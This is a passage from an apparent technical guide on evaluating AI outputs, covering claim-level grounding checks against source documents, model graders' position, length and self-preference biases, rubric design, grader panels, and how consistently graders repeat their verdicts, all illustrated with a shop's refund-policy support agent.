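1. Customers may return a faulty item within 30 days of delivery.
2. The shop refunds the full price to the original payment method.
3. The money arrives within five working days of approval.
4. The shop pays the return postage for faulty items.

The agent's message to the customer contains five claims.

| Claim | Policy sentence | Verdict |
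|---|---|---|
| You can return a faulty kettle within 30 days of delivery. | 1 | Supported |
| We refund the full price to your original payment method. | 2 | Supported |
| The money arrives within five working days of approval, and we will email you when it does. | 3 | Partly supported |
| You pay the return postage. | 4 | Contradicted |
| US law lets you dispute a credit card charge. | None | Absent, though true |

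The score is 0.40 (2 out of 5) if partial support counts for nothing, 0.50 if it counts as half, and 0.60 if it counts in full. With a pass mark of 0.50, the message fails under the first rule and passes under the other two. Splitting the message more finely would separate the email promise from the delivery time and give three supported claims out of six, which is also 0.50. None of these averages distinguishes the postage claim, which could cost the customer money, from the harmless remark about the law. Failing any output that contradicts its source would catch the postage error.

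In 2024, TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, gave half weight to a citation that only partly supported its sentence. Its assessors checked sentences from 45 systems' answers against the first passage each one cited, and labelled the level of support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with GPT-4o's. On 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that people labelled from scratch, the two agreed 56% of the time. GPT-4o chose "partial support" for 36% of the pairs and the assessors for 25%. The assessors chose "no support" about twice as often as GPT-4o did.

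The more credit partial support gets, the more the average score depends on whether humans or GPT-4o did the labelling. With these counts, if partial support got no credit, the average would be 0.41 with the human labels and 0.46 with GPT-4o's. At half weight the averages are 0.53 and 0.64, and at full weight they would be 0.65 and 0.82.

Agreement rose to 72% on another set of topics, where the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. That figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because the label may have influenced the assessors' choices.

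The assessors also made mistakes. When a second person re-examined a sample of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4o in 51% of those labelled from scratch and with the first assessor in 31%. The assessors had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, or had apparently relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o sometimes skipped the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", or gave partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme.

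### Entailment classifiers and language models

Two kinds of model can judge whether a passage supports a claim. An *entailment classifier* is a small model trained on pairs of texts to estimate the probability that the first text implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A *prompted language model*, the kind of model grader described earlier, is usually slower and more expensive, but it can follow a rule such as "ignore rounding differences" and explain its verdict.

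HallDetect uses a classifier with 435 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the language models that do its splitting. It gives each claim the score

highest probability of support in any passage − highest probability of contradiction in any passage.

If any claim scores zero or less, the whole output fails. Otherwise HallDetect takes the geometric mean of the scores (the *n*th root of their product) and fails the output if the mean is below 0.5. A claim that is absent from the source scores close to zero because no passage supports or contradicts it, but a long output can still pass with one. If four claims score 0.95 and an absent one scores 0.01, the mean is 0.38 and the output fails. With nine claims at 0.95 and the same absent claim, the mean is 0.60 and the output passes. If the absent claim scored −0.01 instead, both outputs would fail.

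Kumar and colleagues compared a classifier with a prompted language model on 390 answers that other models had written from given documents. When the classifier checked one pair of texts at a time, it found only 64% of the errors that people had marked. When a program combined the classifier's outputs into a network of claims and evidence, it found 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for the language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms.

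The same system failed on summaries, which usually paraphrase their source. It flagged 96% of the summaries with invented content but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.52. The language model did better on summaries from the same dataset but reached only about 0.70. The classifier had no special training for this work, and it scored 0.62 on a mixed set of fact-checking tasks. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, has a published score of 0.75. A team considering a classifier should test it on paraphrased claims before using it on summaries.

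Access to the source mattered more than the choice of language model. On 1,100 claims, the best of three models scored 0.59 without the source document, and the worst scored 0.78 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

### Supported, correct, complete and useful

A supported claim may still be false, because the source may be wrong. If the bank actually needs ten working days, "the money arrives within five" matches the policy but misleads the customer. The claim about US law is true, but the policy doesn't contain it. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, labels each claim by whether it came from the supplied text or the model's training, and separately by whether it is correct. The models in that study answered questions about a neighbourhood from a short factual brief. The brief's population figure counts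 only residents, so a model could quote it accurately and still wrongly conclude that a business district is quiet at noon.

An output can also be fully supported but leave out what the user needs. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores completeness and relevance separately from support. It includes 144 tests for graders, made by varying the sources and the answer for each of nine questions in 16 ways. One variation distorts a fact, another omits a citation, and another wrongly claims that the sources contain no answer. Some tests use absurd sources, and the grader should give full marks to an answer that repeats them faithfully. Each test specifies the acceptable scores.

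GPT-4 passed 95% of the tests and people passed 96%, while Llama 3 70B, the best openly available model without special training, passed 79%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the tests are now more useful as a template for a team's own tests than as a ranking. The tests also exposed faults in ready-made tools. RAGAS, a popular evaluation package, gave an answer about Pluto 0.75 for support because it included some irrelevant facts, even though the sources backed every claim.

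Correlation with a stronger grader did not reveal such faults. Prometheus 2 was built from Mixtral, a general model, and trained for grading. Its relevance scores correlated better with GPT-4's than Mixtral's did, but it passed only 62% of the relevance tests, while Mixtral passed 81%.

### FACTS Grounding and evasive answers

The easiest way for an answer to avoid unsupported claims is to make very few claims. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported by the financial report but doesn't explain why revenue fell.

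*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's benchmark for answers based on a supplied document. The benchmark has 860 public and 859 private tasks, with documents averaging 2,500 tokens (word pieces) and running up to 32,000. People wrote the requests, which include summarizing, answering questions and rewriting. Three model graders, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each passed a response only if the document supported every claim that needed support. The score was the average of the three graders' pass rates.

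The same models also judged whether each response met the user's request, to catch evasive answers. A response was ruled ineligible and counted as inaccurate only if all three models agreed that it did not. This test lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved the leading model to second place. The test was lenient. The validation figures imply that the individual models missed 63% to 81% of ineligible responses, and requiring all three to agree can only increase the number missed.

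The developers used several graders because models tend to favour their own outputs (see the next section). Here, models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The graders differed more in how strict they were. On the public tasks, GPT-4o passed 71.7% of its own responses, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 86.7% of them.

Version 2, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in December 2025, kept the tasks but replaced the graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised their instructions. Any preference of these graders for their own companies' models would now favour Google and OpenAI over every other developer. Cheng and colleagues compared old and new graders on 320 responses that people had rated. The published precision and recall imply these error rates:

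| Grader and instructions | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, version 1 | 85% | 1% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o, version 1 | 71% | 12% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version 1 | 72% | 21% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, version 2 | 51% | 17% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5, version 2 | 32% | 27% | 71.6% |

The new graders catch more ungrounded responses, but neither is as accurate as a program that passes every response, which would be 78.8% accurate because most responses were grounded. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose graders by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses. The new graders scored about 65 on this measure and the old ones between 53 and 60.

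Better detection did not bring the overall score closer to the human ratings. People rated 79% of the 320 responses as grounded. The old graders passed 86% of them on average and the new ones 70%, so an overestimate of seven points became an underestimate of about eight. A model's scores under the two versions aren't comparable, even though the tasks are the same.

### Difficult sources

Source comparison depends on the grader having the right document, and a *wrong source* can be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues' grader raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no document, 7.5 with the correct document, and 20.9 with the document for a different answer, matched for type of task and length. In the shop, a grader with the dishwasher warranty instead of the refund policy would find most of the agent's claims unsupported. A sudden run of "absent" verdicts is therefore a reason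 to check the document before blaming the agent.

An *updated source* can make an old verdict look like a mistake. If the shop changes the payment time from five working days to ten, a message that was right in May fails against the June policy. Saving the version of the policy that the agent used lets graders check both whether the agent followed it and whether the message is still true.

*When two sources conflict*, HallDetect's formula is unreliable because it picks the best support and the best contradiction independently. Suppose an old help page gives five days and a new one gives ten. A claim of five days might get 0.97 for support from the old page and 0.96 for contradiction from the new one, for a score of 0.01. A claim of ten days would also score close to zero, so tiny differences in probability would decide both verdicts. The grader needs a rule for which document takes precedence,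 such as preferring the most recent one.

Even the most recent document may not show which decision stands if it doesn't mention the earlier one. WINSYN (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) generates email archives of simulated workplace projects, in which later messages can revise or reverse earlier ones. It first writes a daily log of events, then derives both the emails and the reference answers from it. The log records what was finally decided, but the systems being tested are given only the emails. Few real organisations have such a log, so someone has to decide which documents are authoritative before grading starts.

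A *valid inference* may appear nowhere in the source. If the order record shows that the kettle arrived on 1 June, the policy allows the customer to return it until 1 July, but neither document contains that date. A grader that checks one passage at a time will probably call the claim unsupported. In a manual review of 80 verdicts in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, two of the model's five errors were rejections of claims that combined information from several places.

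Looser instructions would accept such claims, but also inferences that go too far. Jacovi and colleagues chose strict instructions for two of their three graders, requiring straightforward, indisputable evidence and allowing outside knowledge only if it is trivial. A shop that wants to accept the July date should put it in the rubric as an example, next to a claim that should fail, such as a promise that the kettle can be exchanged until the same date.

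## Model graders and how often they are right

When a language model grades the agent's reply about the kettle, the grade depends on what the prompt contains, how precise the rubric is, and how a program turns the model's text into a score.

### Building a model grader

A model grader's prompt usually contains the task, the agent's output and the rubric. It may also include a source, a reference answer or the transcript. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three formats. In *direct assessment*, the grader scores one output on a scale, such as 1 to 5. In *pairwise comparison*, it picks the better of two outputs. In *rubric-based evaluation*, it answers yes or no for each item on a list of criteria. Pairwise comparison works well for choosing between two versions of an agent, but the shop can't use it to decide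 whether either version is good enough to release.

A program then has to read the verdict. This is easiest if the prompt asks for a single word or a fixed format, though the model may still return something else. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave unreadable replies, which made up less than 0.1% of the total, a random label so that they would not favour any one answer. If the verdicts are yes or no, the program adds them up, often with weights. In HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chatbots, the grader does not see the weights. Some HealthBench items describe faults, and an answer that matches one loses points.

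Anthropic recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, because otherwise it may invent a reason for its verdict. These answers then need a counting rule. If the grader passes 70 outputs, fails 20 and returns "Unknown" for 10, the success rate is 70% if the unknowns count as failures and 78% if they are excluded. Reporting the unknowns separately makes this choice visible.

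Vague rubric items produce inconsistent verdicts. Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict, and it applies the same standard to rubrics. The shop might improve an item like this:

- Weak: "The reply gives the most up-to-date refund information."
- Repaired: "The reply says that the money arrives within five working days of approval. Fail it if it gives a different period or none."

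The weak item doesn't specify which document or date counts as up to date, so the grader has to guess. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) give "most up-to-date" as an example of an unverifiable requirement. They took their rubric items from published benchmarks and removed about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable.

### Position bias

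*Position bias* is a grader's tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt. To test for it without human labels, an evaluator shows the grader the same two outputs in both orders. The order can't change which output is better, so if the winner changes, at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four graders compare summaries of 200 news articles. The summaries were nearly equal in length, and the graders had to choose a winner. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader and the layout of the prompt. The graders usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came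 second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, these figures were 7% and 26%.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs across four graders, and in 78.8% for Google's Gemma 2. Random choice can't explain the worst cases, because a grader that tossed a coin each time would change the winner in only half of the pairs.

Norman and colleagues instead measure how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. On MT-Bench, this difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the consistent but biased grader described earlier. Order can still affect a grader's choices when the difference is near zero, because preferences for the first and second positions can cancel. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b chose the summary shown first in both orders for 11.3% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs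 and the one shown second for 12.3%. Order therefore decided the winner in almost a quarter of the pairs, but the first position's share of wins was only 0.005 from one half.

The bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model's verdict depended on order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in one. A shop therefore needs to run the test on its own outputs. Grading outputs one at a time doesn't entirely remove the problem, since the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

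A common remedy is to run both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This doubles the number of grading runs and discards any real preference in the pairs recorded as ties. Zarei and colleagues also tried letting the grader answer "equal". By itself, this made verdicts depend on order more often in six of eight combinations of grader and layout, partly because graders switched between a winner and a tie when the order changed.

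The option worked better when the grader assessed four criteria separately and first wrote an analysis of each summary. Swapping the order of the summaries then changed 11% to 36% of verdicts, fewer than with a simple forced choice in seven of the eight combinations. But more than half of the comparisons were ties in both orders, and the same summary won both times in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. The graders were more consistent, but the study had no human labels to show whether they were more accurate.

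### Length bias

*Length bias* is a tendency to favour longer outputs regardless of their content. One test is to count how often the longer of two outputs wins, then repeat the comparison with outputs of equal length. When the models in Zarei and colleagues' study wrote freely, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers made the models revise their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary won 57%.

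Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of their graders, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as graders, so the choice of graders doesn't explain the conflict.

The tasks may explain it, since fourteen extra words in a short summary can hold another important fact, making the longer summary a reasonable choice. Neither study fully separates length from content. The shop could do so by adding a redundant sentence to some replies and checking whether their scores rise.

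### Preference for the grader's own family

Model graders often favour outputs from their own model family, which is a developer's series of related models, such as GPT or Claude. This bias is hard to measure because those outputs may be better.

Awuni and colleagues get around this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the grader. Their four graders came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and none graded its own answers. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points, while the other three gave them an average of 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Every family's answers scored higher with the grader from that family than with the other three on average. The difference ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7.

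With the answers held fixed, Qwen and Yi each have a bias of 7.6 points toward their own family. Comparing each grader's scores for its own family with its scores for the others would have misleadingly shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. Each token of text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the graders as a token of other text, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. All of these models date from 2024.

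Pombal and colleagues tested newer models as graders on criteria that a program can verify. They compared how often a grader wrongly passed failed criteria in its own outputs and in those of unrelated models. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were still correct. A model that missed a bug while writing a program will probably miss it again while grading, so these ratios may reflect repeated mistakes more than favouritism.

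On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Some models have the opposite bias. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own HealthBench answers more harshly than others', and *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B also graded itself too low.

### Accuracy on different tasks

Norman and colleagues also compared their graders' choices with trusted labels on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench contains pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The table shows raw agreement with these labels for four of the 21 graders.

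| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% | 89% |

The four graders score about the same on MT-Bench, which measures how often they agree with people's preferences. On JudgeBench, which tests whether they pick the correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B is wrong about a third of the time, while the two best graders are wrong about 4% of the time. Matching people's preferences is therefore poor evidence that a grader can recognise a correct answer.

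### One rubric or many criteria

In April 2026 the research organisation RAND published a comparison of five ways to prompt a grader. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used four sets of outputs that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests (from a benchmark called HarmBench), 48 answers about biology techniques, and 70 attempts by agents to order DNA. The five graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The methods were:

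- *Single rubric*: the grader receives the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
- *Metaprompting*: a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- *List of items*: the grader judges each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- *Criteria decomposition*: a language model splits the rubric into subcriteria, and a program gives each a weight.
- *Prompt optimisation*: a program called DSPy adjusts the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

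RAND measured a grader's error as the average distance between its score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale. Its main result is that a single rubric cut this error by 9 to 25 percentage points. However, the baseline graders also used a single rubric and were weaker models, so the reduction came mostly from using a better model. Comparing the methods requires results from the same model, as in this table of errors.

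| Outputs | How RAND split the rubric | GPT-4.1, whole | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Weighted subcriteria | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| HarmBench | Weighted subcriteria | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Biology answers | One call per item | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| DNA orders | One call per item | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

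Weighted subcriteria increased the error for all five models on both sets of outputs. Grading each item in a separate call increased the error for all five on the DNA orders but reduced it for three on the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved most, with its error falling from 0.263 to 0.155. The biology set has only 48 answers, so most of the other differences on it could be due to chance.

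More detail in the rubric didn't reliably help either. Metaprompting made little difference for most models on the essays, but on HarmBench it led to three to five times as much error as the original rubric. Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default.

Anthropic's advice seems to contradict this. Anthropic suggests writing a clear rubric for each dimension of a task and using a separate grader for each, but says only that this can help and gives no measurements.

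The two recommendations mostly concern different tasks. RAND's graders had to reproduce one overall score. A grader could judge every subcriterion of an essay correctly and still miss the experts' score because the subcriteria were weighted wrongly. RAND's program had chosen the weights using 85 artificial examples. Anthropic's sample rubric for a support agent lists separate requirements, such as showing empathy and explaining the resolution clearly. A shop using the agent wants to know which requirements it failed, even if grading them separately doesn't make the total more accurate. RAND compared only total scores, so it did not test whether separate graders judge individual criteria better.

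The list-of-items method comes closest to Anthropic's advice, and its results were mixed. Separate calls can also increase self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more of it when graders received one criterion at a time than when they received all of them together.

### Checking rubric items in agents' work

In June 2026, Peng and colleagues tested this kind of item-by-item grading. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 pairs of an output and a rubric item, and the grader has to decide whether the output satisfies the item. In 1,615 pairs, the output is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens. In the other 843, it is a coding agent's transcript, averaging 49,400 tokens and including failed attempts and repairs. Two groups of people independently labelled every pair. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

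Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of 18 graders on the research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on the coding transcripts, with 89.4%, but came fifth on the research reports. Measured against the final labels, the human labellers averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the transcripts, so the best graders were about as accurate as the humans. Graders may be less accurate on everyday rubrics, because the researchers had removed the ambiguous items.

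The longer a rubric is, the more likely a grader is to get at least one item wrong. If a grader is right about each item 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all the items in a ten-item rubric correctly only about 35% of the time.

Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. In *partial satisfaction*, the grader accepts an output that meets only part of the requirement. For example, if an item requires the refund amount and the payment date, the grader might pass a reply that gives only the amount. Gupta and Joshi report that some graders even accept responses with no content. In *requirement expansion*, the grader adds a condition that is not in the rubric. It might fail a reply for not apologising when the item requires only the amount and the date.

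Which of these errors is more common depends on the model and the task. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and often accepted near matches.

Telling the grader to require complete and explicit satisfaction doesn't fix the problem of partial satisfaction for every model. On a sample of the coding items, this instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

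The study also supports Anthropic's advice for long transcripts. When the researchers put four or five items into one call, every grader they tried became less accurate on the coding transcripts, often by more than 10 points. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. Separate calls therefore seem most useful when the evidence for each item is scattered through a long record.

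### Panels of different models

If graders make different mistakes, a majority vote should correct many of them. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs also had labels from 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

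Kohli summarises the problem as a number of *effective votes*. For *k* graders whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ).

The correlation is 0 if the graders' errors are unrelated and 1 if the graders always fail on the same items. It was 0.391 here, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

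Peng and colleagues seem to have found much more variety in graders' errors. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap of errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. But overlap differs from correlation, which compares the number of shared errors with the number expected by chance. Overlap is the share of errors that graders have in common, and it depends heavily on how often they err.

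The two can be approximately converted into each other by assuming that all graders in a study err equally often, and that overlap means the number of items both graders got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong.

| Study | Error rate | Overlap if errors were independent | Actual overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three graders, coding transcripts | about 13% | 7% | 20.6% | about 0.24 |
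| Nine graders, sentence pairs | 32% | 19% | about 42% | 0.39 |

An overlap of 20.6% is about three times what chance would produce for graders this accurate. By Kohli's formula, the three graders would be worth about two independent votes. Their errors are less correlated than those of Kohli's panel, but the gap between the two findings is smaller than it appears from the original figures. The tasks also differ, and Kohli did not test panels on long outputs.

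A panel can still be useful when a team lacks the labelled examples needed to find the best model. Kohli's nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their vote was 4.5 points more accurate than that average. Panels also reduce the effect of any one model's preferences. In Pombal and colleagues' test on simple instructions, a majority vote of five model families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained.

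Kohli also found that all nine models gave the same answer on 319 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. A team that sends only disputed outputs to a human reviewer would miss these errors.

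## Whether a model grader repeats its own verdict

Suppose the shop grades the same reply about the kettle twice, with the same model and rubric, and gets a pass and then a fail. One of the verdicts must be wrong. The disagreement can come from randomness in how the model picks words, rounding on the server that runs it, or a small change in the prompt.

### Random word choice

A language model calculates how likely each next word is, then picks one partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks a less likely word. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one. If a grader at temperature 1 gives "pass" a 70% chance and "fail" a 30% chance, it will fail the reply in about three runs out of ten. A grader that explains its reasoning first makes hundreds of these picks, and an early one can change everything after it, including the verdict.

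*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small test in which a model grader scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of each answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The grader's average scores ranked the answers equally well at every temperature, correlating at about 0.88 with the answers' intended levels. But there were only three levels, set far apart, which made the answers easy to rank.

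### Rounding at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, a model grader often doesn't give the same verdict every time. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

The order of additions varies because a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. Its low-level routines add numbers in an order that suits the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is. The primary account of this effect is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues, published in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes its main claim, that varying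 server load is the primary reason outputs differ. An older explanation attributed the differences to parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how the two accounts differ: the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but a customer can't control which batch a request lands in.

A rounding difference matters only when two words are almost equally likely, because it can then change which one ranks first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the problem is especially pronounced in models that reason at length, where one early word change can lead to a different chain of reasoning. The number and type of processors also affect the result.

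*Aynaz* (2026) describes a tool that explains words in documents, whose developers graded 131 of its answers twice on the same day with the same prompt and model. Between the two runs, they moved the servers from two processors to one. The answers were identical byte for byte, but 24 verdicts changed. Most changes were minor, and no overall score moved by more than one point. Before the move, three runs had given identical verdicts on all 120 answers they shared. A team that repeats its grading only within one session can therefore overestimate its grader's repeatability.

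Routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size solve the problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model but cut throughput by about 61.5%, a loss that another team later reduced to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead, which checks and redoes calculations only for the requests that need it. Both require control of the server, which the shop doesn't have if it pays a provider for access to a model. Even with such control, a grader that assigns nearly equal probability to "pass" and "fail" would just return the same verdict every time.

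### Changes in wording

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also change the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two OpenAI models on ten questions with two equivalent prompts, running each combination 20 times. The grader's majority choice differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 model-question pairs. Some of these majorities might have differed even with the same prompt, because a grader that is evenly split can produce different majorities in two sets of 20 runs.

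*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) separated the effect of changing a grader's instructions from the grader's own inconsistency. GPT-4.1 compared two models' fixed answers to 500 questions at temperature 0, under eight sets of instructions, each run at least twice. Instructions that put accuracy first changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 26.9% of questions compared with the default instructions. Rerunning the default instructions unchanged changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning the accuracy-first instructions changed 19.3%. Subtracting the average of these two figures leaves 6.7 percentage points for the new instructions, about a quarter of the original 26.9%.

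### How often verdicts change

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier had three openly available models each grade the same material three times. On MT-Bench, where a grader picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3 32B. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs. Alpha between different people judging these conversations was 0.478.

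In Yagubyan's main experiment, the two OpenAI models each compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the same question. The median rate across questions was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, but each grader had eight questions where the rate exceeded 20%. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers, so part of this disagreement may be due to position bias. At temperature 0, the two graders' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

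Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) report a much steadier grader in *Rubricon*, a system for writing rubrics. The grader, GPT-5 mini, read a response and a single criterion and answered yes or no. Across eight runs at temperature 1, its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria.

These studies measure disagreement differently. If a grader's verdicts on a question split 40 to 10, 20% of them oppose the majority, but two runs picked at random disagree 33% of the time. The 97.2% figure seems to be the average agreement between pairs of runs, since it fits the reported average kappa of 0.943. That kappa is far above the alphas of 0.265 to 0.563 in *Rating Roulette*, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the gap.

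### What explains the gap

Temperature doesn't explain the difference either, because the steady grader ran at temperature 1, while Yorke's ran at 0 and changed a fifth of its outcomes.

How often a grader repeats its verdict depends heavily on the model used. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four graders on one cloud platform at temperature 0. Each grader compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline in ten repeated runs. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 are benchmarks of open-ended requests. One run on AlpacaEval 2 was not completed.

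| Grader | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, was about 40 times as consistent as Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari could not rule out that the platform sometimes reused stored replies, which would make the measured rates of inconsistency too low.

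Close calls account for most of the changes. Gemini's verdict changed at least once in ten runs on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. Yorke found the same pattern. Rerunning the grader changed the outcome for 43.4% of questions where a separate run had scored the two answers as equal, but for only about 5% where that run had shown a strong preference.

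The *type of question* has a smaller effect. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the same models judge whether a summary was consistent with its article. Alpha was higher for all three on this yes-or-no question than on MT-Bench, by a wide margin for Qwen3 (0.788 compared with 0.563) but only slightly for Llama (0.326 compared with 0.265).

A model grader can repeat its scores consistently even on a fine scale. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models graded responses from 0 to 100 in three runs. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and the other did so for 92.3%.

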